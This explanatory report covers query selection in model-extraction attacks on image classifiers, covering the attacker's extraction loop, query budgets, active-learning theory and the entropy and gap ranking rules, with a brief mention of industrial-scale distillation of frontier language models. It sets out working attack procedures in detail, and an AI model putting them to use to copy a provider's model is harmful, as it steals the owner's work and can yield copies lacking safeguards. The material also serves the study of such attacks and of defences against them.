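# Choosing queries for model extraction: entropy, probability gap, greedy core-set and DeepFool selection

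## What is model extraction, and where does query selection come in?

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack on a machine-learning model that someone else owns and runs. The attacker cannot open the model or copy its files, and can only send inputs and read the outputs. With enough of these input-output pairs, the attacker can train a model that behaves in much the same way. The model under attack is the victim model (some papers prefer target model, secret model or oracle), and the attacker's copy is the substitute model. Image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, are the most common victims in the research. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of machine-learning models, 47 of which attack image classifiers.

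The attack is possible because cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell predictions through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send an input and receive an output. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers typically charge per query. The attacker therefore works within a query budget, the total number of inputs they may send to the victim. Unlabelled inputs cost very little by comparison, since anyone can download a hundred thousand photographs. Query selection means choosing which of those photographs to send within the budget.

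*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives for model extraction. The first is theft, in which the attacker wants to use the model without paying for the data, expertise and computing that went into it. The second is reconnaissance, in which the attacker wants a copy to study. With full access to the copy, they can find adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them), many of which will also fool the original model, or test whether a particular record was in the original model's training data.

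In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, that six companies had taken billions of tokens of output from American frontier models, across millions of requests, since at least late 2024. Extraction is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a copy can acquire a model's dangerous skills without its safeguards. Both documents concern language models, where extraction is usually called distillation. The experiments on selection rules described here use far smaller classifiers, and their percentages do not carry over to a chatbot.

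### What the attacker knows and receives

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) define a threat model in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, stating what the attacker knows and can do. The attacker knows whether the victim takes images or text and which classes it can output, but has no access to its parameters, gradients or training data. The attacker may or may not know the victim's architecture. Pal and colleagues report their main results with the same architecture for the victim and the copy, because this produces the best copies and because other techniques exist for discovering an architecture from outside. Each query has a cost, which can represent money or a provider's limit on requests from one source.

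What comes back from a query varies from one service to another. A hard label is the victim's top class and nothing else. A soft label is the full list of probabilities that the victim assigns to the classes. (Some services also return explanations, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction, but the selection rules make no use of them.)

Those probabilities come from a function called softmax. A neural network classifier first computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit, and softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

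$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an input raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The hard label is class 1. An input with probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 would get the same hard label, and an attacker who saw only hard labels could not tell the two inputs apart.

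The second of those inputs has two classes almost tied for first place. Inputs where the top two classes tie exactly form the decision boundary, which separates inputs the model assigns to different classes. Copying a classifier's predictions therefore means copying its decision boundaries. The attacker can't see the victim's boundaries directly and has only labelled points on either side of them. But they have complete access to the substitute's boundaries, and much of query selection uses these as a rough guide to where the victim's lie.

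### Where the queries come from

An attacker selects queries from a pool, the collection of unlabelled inputs that they hold. Two kinds of pool recur in the experiments. An in-distribution pool holds the same kind of data that the victim's owner used for training, such as traffic-sign photographs for a traffic-sign classifier. A public pool holds natural data from some other domain. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of the 2019 work, uses the same pool for every image victim. This is a shrunken, unannotated subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 100,000 pictures for training and 20,000 for validation. The image victims classify handwritten digits, small colour photographs and German traffic signs. For text, the pool consists of sentences from Wikipedia.

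Researchers use the term "problem-domain data" inconsistently. It often means an in-distribution pool, but Oliynyk and colleagues reserve it for data with the same subject matter as the victim's training data and a different distribution, such as traffic signs photographed in another country. They call data from the victim's own distribution "original". Usage can also differ when an experimenter splits a standard dataset in half, trains the victim on one half and gives the other to the attacker. Some researchers would call the attacker's half problem-domain data because the victim never saw it. Oliynyk and colleagues call it original because the two halves have the same distribution, which matches how this report uses "in-distribution".

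The number of queries an attack uses depends a good deal on the kind of pool. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tabulates query counts for different attacks. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier (ten classes of small colour photographs), active-learning attacks with problem-domain data use 1,000 to 9,000 queries, while two attacks that use natural pictures from outside the domain use 1,000 to 50,000. The attacks differ in more than their data, so the pool doesn't explain the whole difference, but an attacker with the right kind of data clearly has an advantage. Whether such an attacker is realistic depends on the victim, since medical scans are much harder to find than photographs of road signs.

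### Two ways to judge a copy

The first measure of success is agreement, which many papers call fidelity: the share of test inputs on which the substitute and the victim predict the same class. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the victim predicts on input $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ for the class that the substitute predicts. Over $M$ test inputs,

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big],$$

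where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The true class of $x_i$ appears nowhere in this formula. It does appear in task accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the substitute is right:

$$\text{Task accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

with $y_i$ the true class.

Agreement with the victim and task accuracy are equal if the victim never errs. Otherwise they diverge, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the victim's mistakes and an accurate one has to avoid them. Suppose the victim is right on 90 test inputs out of 100. A substitute that always agrees with it has a task accuracy of 90%, and a substitute with perfect task accuracy agrees with it on 90% of the inputs. If agreement is 80%, task accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how many of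 the disagreements fall on inputs the victim gets right.

Attackers who want to steal a model care mostly about task accuracy, while those doing reconnaissance care mostly about agreement with the target. Jagielski and colleagues consider task accuracy the easier goal because the copy need not match the target's errors. They also argue that no attack that works by training on labels will reach perfect agreement on every possible input. One supporting result is that, for deep networks with random weights, the number of examples needed by a broad class of learning algorithms, including ordinary gradient descent, grows exponentially with depth. Real classifiers are not random networks, and agreement on natural test data can be very high. But that agreement may not extend to other inputs, so two models that agree on 98% of photographs may disagree far more often on deliberately distorted ones.

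Pal and colleagues test on the held-out portion of the victim's own dataset, which the attacker never sees, so the experimenters can compute agreement on these inputs but the attacker cannot. Comparing agreement across papers also requires care. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the image-classifier attacks by what the attacker knows (kind of data, kind of output, architecture) and found at most 11 papers in any one category. They consider comparisons meaningful only within a category, so 85% agreement with soft labels and 80% with hard labels do not show which attack is better.

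### Choosing from a pool, or making inputs up

This kind of query selection comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with labels being hard to obtain. In pool-based active learning, which *k-Volume* (2026) describes in general form, the learner has a pool of $n$ unlabelled inputs but can obtain only $B$ labels, with $B$ much smaller than $n$. A query function picks which inputs to label next, usually in batches, with the aim of training the best possible classifier from $B$ labels. In the stream-based variant, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately and permanently whether to label each one. Pool-based selection is less restrictive because the learner can compare all the candidates before requesting any labels.

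The alternative is to generate inputs. The simplest option is random noise, which Pal and colleagues tested against image classifiers with a dozen convolutional layers. After 100,000 noise queries to the CIFAR-10 victim, the substitute agreed with it on 10.62% of test images, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. With 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, agreement was 63.75%. Noise did poorly because the victim classified most of it as frogs, and the digit classifier labeled most of its noise "6", so the attacker rarely received examples of the other classes.

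One family of more sophisticated query generators starts from a few real inputs and shifts each in the direction that most changes the substitute's output. Another trains a second network to produce images on which the victim and substitute disagree. This second approach requires no real data, but Dziedzic and colleagues say it takes 2 million queries against a digit classifier and 20 million against a CIFAR-10 classifier. In pool-based selection, every query is an unaltered natural input, so the attacker doesn't have to learn what natural inputs look like. Using natural inputs also affects how conspicuous the queries are, which is covered in the discussion of detection.

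### The extraction loop

A selection rule needs a model to score the pool. The victim can't do this, because each score would require a query. Instead, the substitute scores the pool, even while it is still a poor copy, and improves as labels come in. Pal and colleagues' procedure runs as follows.

1. The attacker draws a seed set at random from the pool. No rule can help at this point, because there is no substitute yet.
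2. The attacker sends the seed set to the victim and records the labels.
3. The attacker trains a substitute on the labelled inputs.
4. The attacker runs every remaining pool input through the substitute and applies the selection rule to the results, which gives each input a score.
5. The attacker sends the batch with the best scores to the victim, adds the new labels to the old ones, and trains a new substitute from scratch on all of them. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat until the budget is gone.

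Step 4 uses no victim queries. The substitute runs on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker can process the whole pool as often as they like, using only electricity and time. The attacker also has the substitute's full softmax output for every input, so a rule that depends on probabilities still works when the victim returns only hard labels.

Step 5 trains the substitute from scratch. In the 2019 experiments, every training run starts from the same random weights, so a later substitute differs from an earlier one mainly because it has seen more labels. The drawback is computing time, since each round can take up to 1,000 passes over the labelled data.

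The budget has to cover more than the selected batches. Pal and colleagues set aside 20% of it for validation, meaning labelled inputs that the attacker keeps out of training and uses to decide which version of the substitute to keep. This is the attacker's replacement for the test data they cannot see. A further 10% goes to the seed set. If $B$ is the total budget, $\eta$ the validation share, $k_0$ the size of the seed set and $N$ the number of rounds, the batch in each round is

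$$k = \frac{(1-\eta)B - k_0}{N}.$$

With a budget of 10,000 queries and 10 rounds, 2,000 queries go to validation and 1,000 to the seed set. That leaves 7,000, or 700 a round. The first substitute trains on 1,000 labelled inputs, the next on 1,700, and the last on 8,000. This takes eleven training runs, one before each of the ten selections and one at the end.

With a pool of 100,000 training pictures, the substitute scores 99,000 pictures in the first round and 92,700 in the tenth. That makes close to 960,000 evaluations over the ten rounds, compared with 10,000 queries to the victim. The attacker accepts almost a hundred evaluations per query because computation is easier to get than labels. Three in every ten queries are random whichever rule the attacker adopts, so the rule chooses at most 70% of them.

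The attacker can choose the number of rounds, and using more rounds means smaller batches and scores that are updated more often. With 20 rounds, the batch shrinks to 350 queries for the same total. Pal and colleagues tried 20 rounds on four image victim models, and separately tried soft labels instead of hard ones. The table shows percentage agreement at a budget of 10,000 queries, using the best-performing rule in each case.

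| Victim's task | Hard labels, 10 rounds | Hard labels, 20 rounds | Soft labels, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.80 | 96.74 | 98.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.51 | 78.84 | 82.13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 64.20 | 64.23 | 77.29 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 72.71 | 72.78 | 86.90 |

Doubling the rounds added about five points on clothing and one on digits. On CIFAR-10 the difference was negligible, at three test images out of 10,000. Soft labels helped on every task, adding 13 and 14 points on the two hardest. Pal and colleagues suggest this is because a soft label gives the substitute a target value for every class, while a hard label identifies only the top one.

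### A labeller that is itself a model

The loop resembles the one used in active learning to save on annotation. In ordinary active learning, the labeller is typically a person, perhaps a paid crowd worker, and the theory treats the label as the truth. In extraction the labeller is another model, as Pal and colleagues remark, and this changes how useful a label is.

A model normally returns the same output for the same input, so an attacker gains nothing from repeating a query. Human annotators, by contrast, may disagree about a blurred photograph, so a careful project will pay for several opinions. Repeating a query can help an attacker if the model's owner deliberately distorts the answers, which the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends for suspected distillation attempts.

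The victim also makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants a model that agrees with the victim, every label is correct, because the goal is to copy whatever the victim predicts. If the attacker wants a model that is accurate on the task, the victim's mistakes are bad training data. Because these mistakes are systematic, collecting more labels from the same victim will not average them out.

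Images from a public pool may have no correct label. A German traffic-sign classifier shown a photograph of a spaniel must still return one of its 43 classes. The substitute can learn from that label because it records how the victim behaves in that region of the input space. The agreement figures for random ImageNet pictures show that a copy trained entirely on such labels can still recognise a fair share of real signs. However, the selection rules of ordinary active learning were designed for data with sensible labels, so they may not choose the most useful images from such a pool.

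The last difference is that a victim model may return soft labels, which give a probability for each class. A human annotator would label an image "frog", while a victim may return 0.55 for frog, 0.40 for deer and a little for everything else. From this, the attacker learns that the input lies near the boundary between frog and deer. Many services return only the top class or the top few, so Pal and colleagues ran their main experiments with hard labels, which give only the top class.

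### Four rules for ranking the pool

Everything in the loop except step 4 is the same whichever rule the attacker adopts. Four rules recur in the extraction literature, all of them computed on the current substitute:

- The entropy rule picks the inputs whose predicted probabilities are most evenly spread over the classes.
- The gap rule, also known as margin sampling, picks the inputs whose two most probable classes are closest together in probability.
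- The greedy k-center rule, also known as the core-set rule, repeatedly picks the input that lies farthest from everything already chosen.
- The DeepFool rule picks the inputs that need the smallest alteration to change the substitute's prediction, and sends them to the victim unaltered.

Dziedzic and colleagues list these four rules as the options for an attacker who holds a pool of in-distribution inputs, and they name Pal and colleagues' 2019 preprint as their main source. The preprint includes the entropy, k-center and DeepFool rules and a combination of the last two, but not the gap rule. Its pools are public rather than in-distribution, so the evidence for the gap rule comes from a different setting than most of the evidence for the other three.

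## Why should choosing queries reduce the number needed?

A selection rule justifies its computing time only if the substitute learns more from some queries than from others. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) gives the main theoretical argument that it does. The paper treats extraction as active learning, with the attacker as the learner and the victim as the annotator, so theorems about how many labels a learner needs also apply to how many queries an attacker needs. For some simple classifiers, a learner who chooses examples well needs exponentially fewer labels than one who picks them at random.

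### Finding a threshold on a line

In the simplest example, the victim takes a single number between 0 and 1 and returns −1 below some threshold and +1 above it. The attacker wants to locate the threshold to within 0.01.

With random queries, the attacker learns only that the threshold lies between the highest input that returned −1 and the lowest that returned +1. After $n$ queries, each of these inputs is typically about $1/n$ away from the threshold, so reaching an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 queries. Most of these queries add no information, because once the attacker knows that 0.3 returns −1 and 0.4 returns +1, a query at 0.8 can only return +1.

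Binary search avoids this waste by querying the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. If the threshold is 0.37, the first query, at 0.5, returns +1, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.5. The second, at 0.25, returns −1, and the third, at 0.375, returns +1. After seven queries the interval runs from about 0.367 to 0.375, a width of 1/128. The advantage grows with the precision required. Reaching an error of 0.0001 takes roughly 10,000 random queries but 14 chosen ones.

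Being limited to a pool of inputs matters little here. If the attacker sorts a pool of 1,000 inputs, binary search needs 10 queries to find where the labels change, and the attacker can infer the other 990 labels without querying them. The only loss is precision, because the threshold could be anywhere between the two neighbouring inputs where the label changes.

### From a line to many dimensions

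A halfspace is a classifier that divides its input space in two with a flat boundary. If an input $x$ has $d$ features and $w$ is a list of $d$ weights, the halfspace is

$$f_w(x) = \text{sign}\big(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d\big),$$

and its boundary passes through the origin. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker will tolerate disagreement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite results showing that, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, a learner needs about

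$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} \ \text{random labels, or} \quad d\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{chosen labels.}$$

For 64 features and an error of 0.01, these expressions come to 6,400 and about 425 (using logarithms to base 2). Both omit constants, so neither predicts the actual number of queries, but the gap between them widens as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, as it did on the line.

The second figure is close to the best possible with hard labels. As Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) note in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, describing a halfspace to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and a two-class hard label carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit only when the attacker considers both labels equally likely. A random query usually lands far from the boundary, where the attacker could have guessed the label.

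When a logistic-regression victim returns soft labels, it hardly matters which inputs the attacker queries. The model passes a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, through a fixed curve, so the attacker can recover that sum from each probability. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With $d$ features, any $d+1$ independent equations determine the model exactly. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used a ten-class version of this attack on a digit classifier they had trained on Amazon's service. The attack took 650 queries, cost $0.07 and produced a copy that matched the original on every input tested.

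With hard labels, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed about as many queries as the formula predicts. They measured error as the distance between the victim's weight vector and the copy's, both scaled to length one, and stopped at 0.0001. A 64-feature digit classifier took 900 queries and a 30-feature breast-cancer classifier took 400, while $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ gives about 850 and 400.

The bound for chosen labels also depends on how the inputs are distributed. It holds for log-concave distributions, which include the bell-shaped Gaussian, but can fail for others. For example, suppose 100 inputs are evenly spaced around a circle and the victim's boundary is a straight line that cuts off at most one of them. Each query that returns the majority label rules out only that input as the exception, so finding which input, if any, is cut off can take 100 queries however the attacker chooses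 them. This example allows boundaries that don't pass through the origin, but *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) includes a proof that, with three or more features, some distributions force every active learner to use at least $1/\varepsilon$ labels even when the boundary must pass through the origin.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn against reading too much into such lower bounds. They show that active learning often helps as the required error approaches zero, even for problems where researchers had thought it useless. On the circle, for example, an attacker who has found the exception can then search for the exact position of the line. An attacker whose budget runs out before finding the exception doesn't get this benefit.

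### Generated queries and fixed pools

In active learning theory, query synthesis, or learning with membership queries, means making up inputs instead of choosing them from a pool. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think it is the better model of an attacker, because a prediction API will answer any well-formed input and query synthesis assumes nothing about what data the attacker holds. Human annotators may be unable to label made-up inputs, but a victim model labels them as easily as any others.

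Their formal argument linking the two fields assumes an attacker who knows the type of model but not its parameters, may send up to $q$ queries, and succeeds if the copy's error is at most $\varepsilon$. If a query-synthesis algorithm can learn that type of model with $q$ queries, the attacker can run it against the victim and succeed with the same number of queries and the same probability. Any improvement in query synthesis therefore also improves extraction.

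Restricting the attacker to a pool can greatly increase the number of labels it needs. Diakonikolas and colleagues study halfspaces whose boundary may lie anywhere, with Gaussian inputs, so one class can be much rarer than the other. They prove that a learner with a pool of $m$ inputs needs about $d/(\varepsilon \log m)$ labels, ignoring smaller factors. Because the bound depends on $m$ only through its logarithm, enlarging the pool from ten thousand inputs to a hundred million only halves it. To do substantially better than random labelling, the learner needs a pool exponentially large in $d$.

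Examples of the rare class are hard to find, and each one helps little in finding the next. If one input in a thousand belongs to the rare class, finding the first example takes about 1,000 queries. In high dimensions any two random inputs are almost perpendicular, so the first example gives very little guidance about where in the pool to find the second, which takes roughly another 1,000. The average of the examples points clearly towards the boundary only after the learner has found about $d$ of them. A learner that generates its own queries has to search only once, and then needs only about $d$ times a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ further queries. A learner that already has a few examples of the rare class can skip the search.

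For image classifiers, this theory leaves out an advantage of choosing queries from a pool, which is that the pool can contain real photographs. An attacker normally cares about agreement on photographs, and almost all possible arrays of pixels look nothing like one. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, queries generated as random noise produced a copy no better than guessing, although noise is a poor choice of generated query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede a related limitation of their own measure of success, the distance between two weight vectors, which often has no direct correlation with the error rate on real data.

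### Querying near the substitute's boundary

Before this theoretical work, Tramèr and colleagues had borrowed from active learning in a method they call adaptive retraining. It follows much the same loop as Pal and colleagues' procedure, except that the attacker generates the inputs. In the first round, the attacker queries points drawn uniformly from the input space. In each later round, the attacker queries the same number of new points along the substitute's decision boundary, where the substitute is least certain.

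Tramèr and colleagues compared adaptive retraining with uniform random queries and with line search, which runs a binary search between inputs of different classes to find points near the victim's boundary. All three methods used hard labels. Adaptive retraining was the most efficient for two-class linear models, where it needed an average of 827 queries to produce a copy that matched the victim on over 99% of tested inputs. It also performed best on linear models with more than two classes. Line search was no better than uniform queries on those models, perhaps because its queries were split among several boundaries.

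Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended the method for kernel support vector machines (SVMs), which can have curved boundaries. A kernel SVM compares an input with stored examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and computes

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i) + b,$$

where $K$ measures similarity and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. The sign of $\hat y(x)$ gives the class, and a value near zero means that the input is close to the boundary. Their method, extended adaptive training, generates a set of random points in each round, computes $|\hat y(x)|$ for each one on the substitute, and sends only the point with the smallest value to the victim. The substitute then retrains on the answer.

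They report that this improves query efficiency by 5 to 224 times for kernel SVMs. The baseline is their own rerun of Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive retraining, rather than random queries. The ratios below are calculated from their query counts, which give 227 for the Adult dataset instead of the reported 224.

| Dataset | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy (%) | Extended version: queries | Accuracy (%) | Ratio of queries |
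|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5 | 1,001 | 94.5 | 11 |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3 | 119 | 96.4 | 9 |
| Adult | 10,901 | 96.98 | 48 | 98.2 | 227 |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5 | 166 | 94.8 | 5 |

The largest ratio comes from one dataset, and the other three range from 5 to 11. On those three, the extended version also produced a less accurate copy, by 3 to 4 percentage points. Adaptive retraining might have reached that lower accuracy with far fewer queries than the table lists for it, so the ratios do not compare query counts at equal accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the baseline as using line search, in which every step uses a query, so part of the gain comes from searching on the substitute, which requires no queries. That is a good reason to score candidates locally, but it is little evidence of how much a selection rule gains over random queries.

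Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) offer a more direct comparison in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, although they were not attacking a model. Their linear classifier separated handwritten 3s from 5s about as well as one trained on every label, using less than a third of the labels. With decision trees on five other datasets, their method used between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower than with full labelling to 0.8 points higher. These savings are useful, but much smaller than the reduction from 100 queries to 7.

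### When no substitute fits the victim exactly

The exponential savings require that some setting of the substitute's parameters reproduces the victim perfectly. If the victim is a decision tree and the attacker trains a halfspace, there may be no such setting. Let $\eta$ be the error rate of the best substitute of the chosen type, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the additional error that the attacker will accept. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that there are data distributions on which any active learner needs about $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened this to

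$$\frac{d\,\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{chosen labels, compared with} \quad \frac{d\,\eta}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{random labels.}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible combination. For halfspaces through the origin, it equals the number of features.

The bound for chosen labels is $\eta$ times the bound for random ones. If the best substitute is wrong on 10% of inputs, the bounds for an additional error of 0.01 are $100d$ chosen labels and $1{,}000d$ random ones, again ignoring constants. Reducing the additional error to 0.001 multiplies both bounds by 100, so choosing still reduces the bound tenfold. With a perfect fit, the same reduction in error would raise the bound for chosen labels only from about $6.6d$ to $10d$.

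These are worst cases, and *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) cites work that finds larger gains under milder assumptions about noise. The proof also doesn't apply directly to an ordinary victim. Beygelzimer and colleagues construct inputs whose labels are almost coin tosses, so the learner must query each one many times to find the more common answer. A victim that always gives the same answer to the same input has no such noise, even if the substitute can't represent that victim. The bound is more relevant to a victim that randomises its answers.

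### How much of this applies to deep networks?

Tramèr and colleagues tried adaptive retraining on neural networks and found little benefit over uniform random queries at the budgets they tested. Their largest budget, 100 queries per parameter, averaged 108,200 queries, which implies networks of about a thousand parameters each, tiny by current standards. At that budget, the copies agreed with the original networks on 99.16% of test inputs.

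An attacker who knows the victim's architecture is guaranteed that a perfect substitute exists, but training may not find it. An attacker who guesses the architecture wrong may not have even that guarantee. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that queries chosen to suit one type of model may be poor training data for another, and consider it unclear how well query synthesis works when the attacker has assumed the wrong type.

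Worst-case bounds of this kind don't explain what happens in practice. If $d$ for a network is comparable to its number of weights, which can run to millions, then even $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is far larger than the 10,000 queries that Pal and colleagues allowed, yet their copies did much better than guessing. The algorithms behind the bounds also keep track of every hypothesis that is still consistent with the answers, and stop when few remain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe that analysis as very complicated for deep networks and leave it to future work.

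Like binary search, the entropy, gap and DeepFool rules favour inputs near a boundary. But the boundary they use is the substitute's, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the victim on the line also returns −1 for every input above 0.9. Binary search for the threshold at 0.37 starts at 0.5 and never queries anything higher, so the copy remains wrong on a tenth of all inputs. A hundred random queries would put about ten points in that region. Beygelzimer and colleagues guard against this kind of failure by choosing inputs with carefully set probabilities and giving more weight to those unlikely to be chosen. The usual selection rules have no such correction, although the random seed set provides some protection.

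Sending queries in batches weakens the analogy further. An attacker who sends seven queries at once, all as close as possible to the midpoint of the interval, learns little more than from a single query there. Even for halfspaces, uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than an algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee in *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020). The $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bound does not apply to any of the four rules. The greedy k-center rule has its own theoretical bound, but that bound limits a different quantity under different assumptions.

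## How do the entropy and gap rules score an input?

The entropy and gap rules both work from the probabilities that the substitute assigns to the classes. For an input $x$, number these probabilities from largest to smallest, so that $p_1$ belongs to the most probable class and $p_K$ to the least. The entropy rule computes

$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

for every input in the pool and queries the inputs with the highest values. The gap rule computes

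$$G(x) = p_1 - p_2$$

and queries the inputs with the lowest values.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when every class is equally likely. The gap ranges from 1 for a certain prediction to 0 for an exact tie between the top two classes. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Another base would multiply every entropy score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Dropping the minus sign from either formula would select the inputs the substitute is most certain about, because the rule would then maximise $\sum p_i \log p_i$ or minimise $p_1p_2$.

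### Three inputs and two different choices

Suppose the substitute has three classes and the pool holds three inputs.

| Input | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

The entropy rule picks B and the gap rule picks A. Entropy sums a contribution from every class. In A, the two leading classes contribute about 0.35 each and the third only 0.05, while in B all three contribute about 0.36, which brings the total close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. The gap rule compares only the top two classes, which are almost tied in A and ten percentage points apart in B.

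The more classes there are, the more the low-probability ones can add to the entropy. Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2009), in *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification*, illustrate this with two images in a ten-class problem. The classifier gives classes 4 and 5 similar probabilities for the first image, and the entropy is 1.34. For the second, class 4 is clearly the most probable, but small probabilities on the remaining classes raise the entropy to 1.69. The entropy rule would query the second image, even though the classifier is more confident about it. Joshi and colleagues proposed the gap rule, which they called best-versus-second-best, to correct this.

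The effect can be extreme for a German traffic-sign classifier, which has 43 classes. An input with probability 0.50 on each of two signs has an entropy of 0.693. An input with 0.90 on one sign and the other 0.10 spread evenly over the remaining 42 has an entropy of 0.699, so the entropy rule would rank it slightly higher than the tie. Real softmax outputs are seldom spread so evenly, but many small probabilities can still raise entropy more than a near-tie between the top two classes does.

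### Why the rules agree on two classes

With only two classes, the rules always produce the same ranking. The probabilities add up to one, so a gap of $g$ means that $p_1 = (1+g)/2$ and $p_2 = (1-g)/2$. The entropy is then a function of $g$ alone:

$$H(g) = -\frac{1+g}{2}\log\frac{1+g}{2} - \frac{1-g}{2}\log\frac{1-g}{2}.$$

Its derivative is

$$\frac{dH}{dg} = -\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+g}{1-g},$$

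which is negative for every $g$ between 0 and 1. A smaller gap therefore always means a higher entropy.

The proof fails with a third class because the gap no longer determines the probabilities. Input A has a gap of 0.01, and so does an input with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, whose entropy is 1.10. The gap rule rates the two as equally useful. *Active Learning*, Gondara's slides on a survey of the field, mentions this limitation for problems with very many classes.

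These rules began with the two-class case. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced uncertainty sampling to train classifiers that decide whether a news headline belongs to a category. They selected the headlines whose estimated probability of belonging was closest to 0.5, where the entropy is highest and the gap is smallest. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023), which presents an extraction attack with its own selection method, credits the entropy rule to Lewis and Gale. For margin-based selection, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (Li, Yi and Zhang, 2018) cites several earlier papers, including work from 2001 on hidden Markov models, which label sequences such as the words in a text.

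Lewis and Gale reported that uncertainty sampling cut the number of labels needed by as much as 500-fold. Each run began with three headlines known to belong to the category and added 249 batches of four, for a total of 999 labels from a collection of 319,463 headlines. Random sampling was a weak baseline because the categories were rare, each containing between 7 and 49 of every 10,000 headlines. Lewis and Gale point out that if one text in a thousand belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no examples of it. There is less room for such a gain against a victim model that returns each of its ten classes often.

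### What the victim's answer adds

If the substitute's probabilities were correct, entropy would equal the average amount of information in the victim's hard label. Converted from nats, that is 1.07 bits for A and 1.57 bits for B. B's label would also have a 60% chance of contradicting the substitute's prediction, compared with 50% for A. Karmakar and Basu describe a least confidence rule that ranks inputs by this chance alone and would also pick B. Under this assumption, the entropy rule makes the better choice.

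The argument for the gap rule is that a copy needs accurate decision boundaries, and the gap is zero exactly on the substitute's boundary. If the substitute's probabilities are a reasonable guide to the victim's answers, the victim will almost certainly assign A to one of its two leading classes, and the answer shows which side of the boundary between them A is on. B is further from a tie, and the victim's answer for it gives information about three pairs of classes. Neither score measures how much an input would have to change to reach the boundary. The DeepFool rule estimates this.

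Joshi and colleagues make this argument more precisely for support vector machines that train a separate classifier for each pair of classes. Ten classes require 45 classifiers. If an image belongs to class 4, its label can change only the nine that separate class 4 from another class. The label isn't known in advance, so the best guess is the most probable class. The least certain of that class's nine classifiers is the one that separates it from the second most probable class, and the gap measures that classifier's uncertainty. A neural network has no separate classifier for each pair, so the argument applies to it only loosely.

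Joshi and colleagues also point out that classes with very low probabilities are rarely correct once the classifier has enough training data, yet entropy still includes them. This objection is good in their ten-class example but weaker for input B, where the two less likely classes each have a 30% chance.

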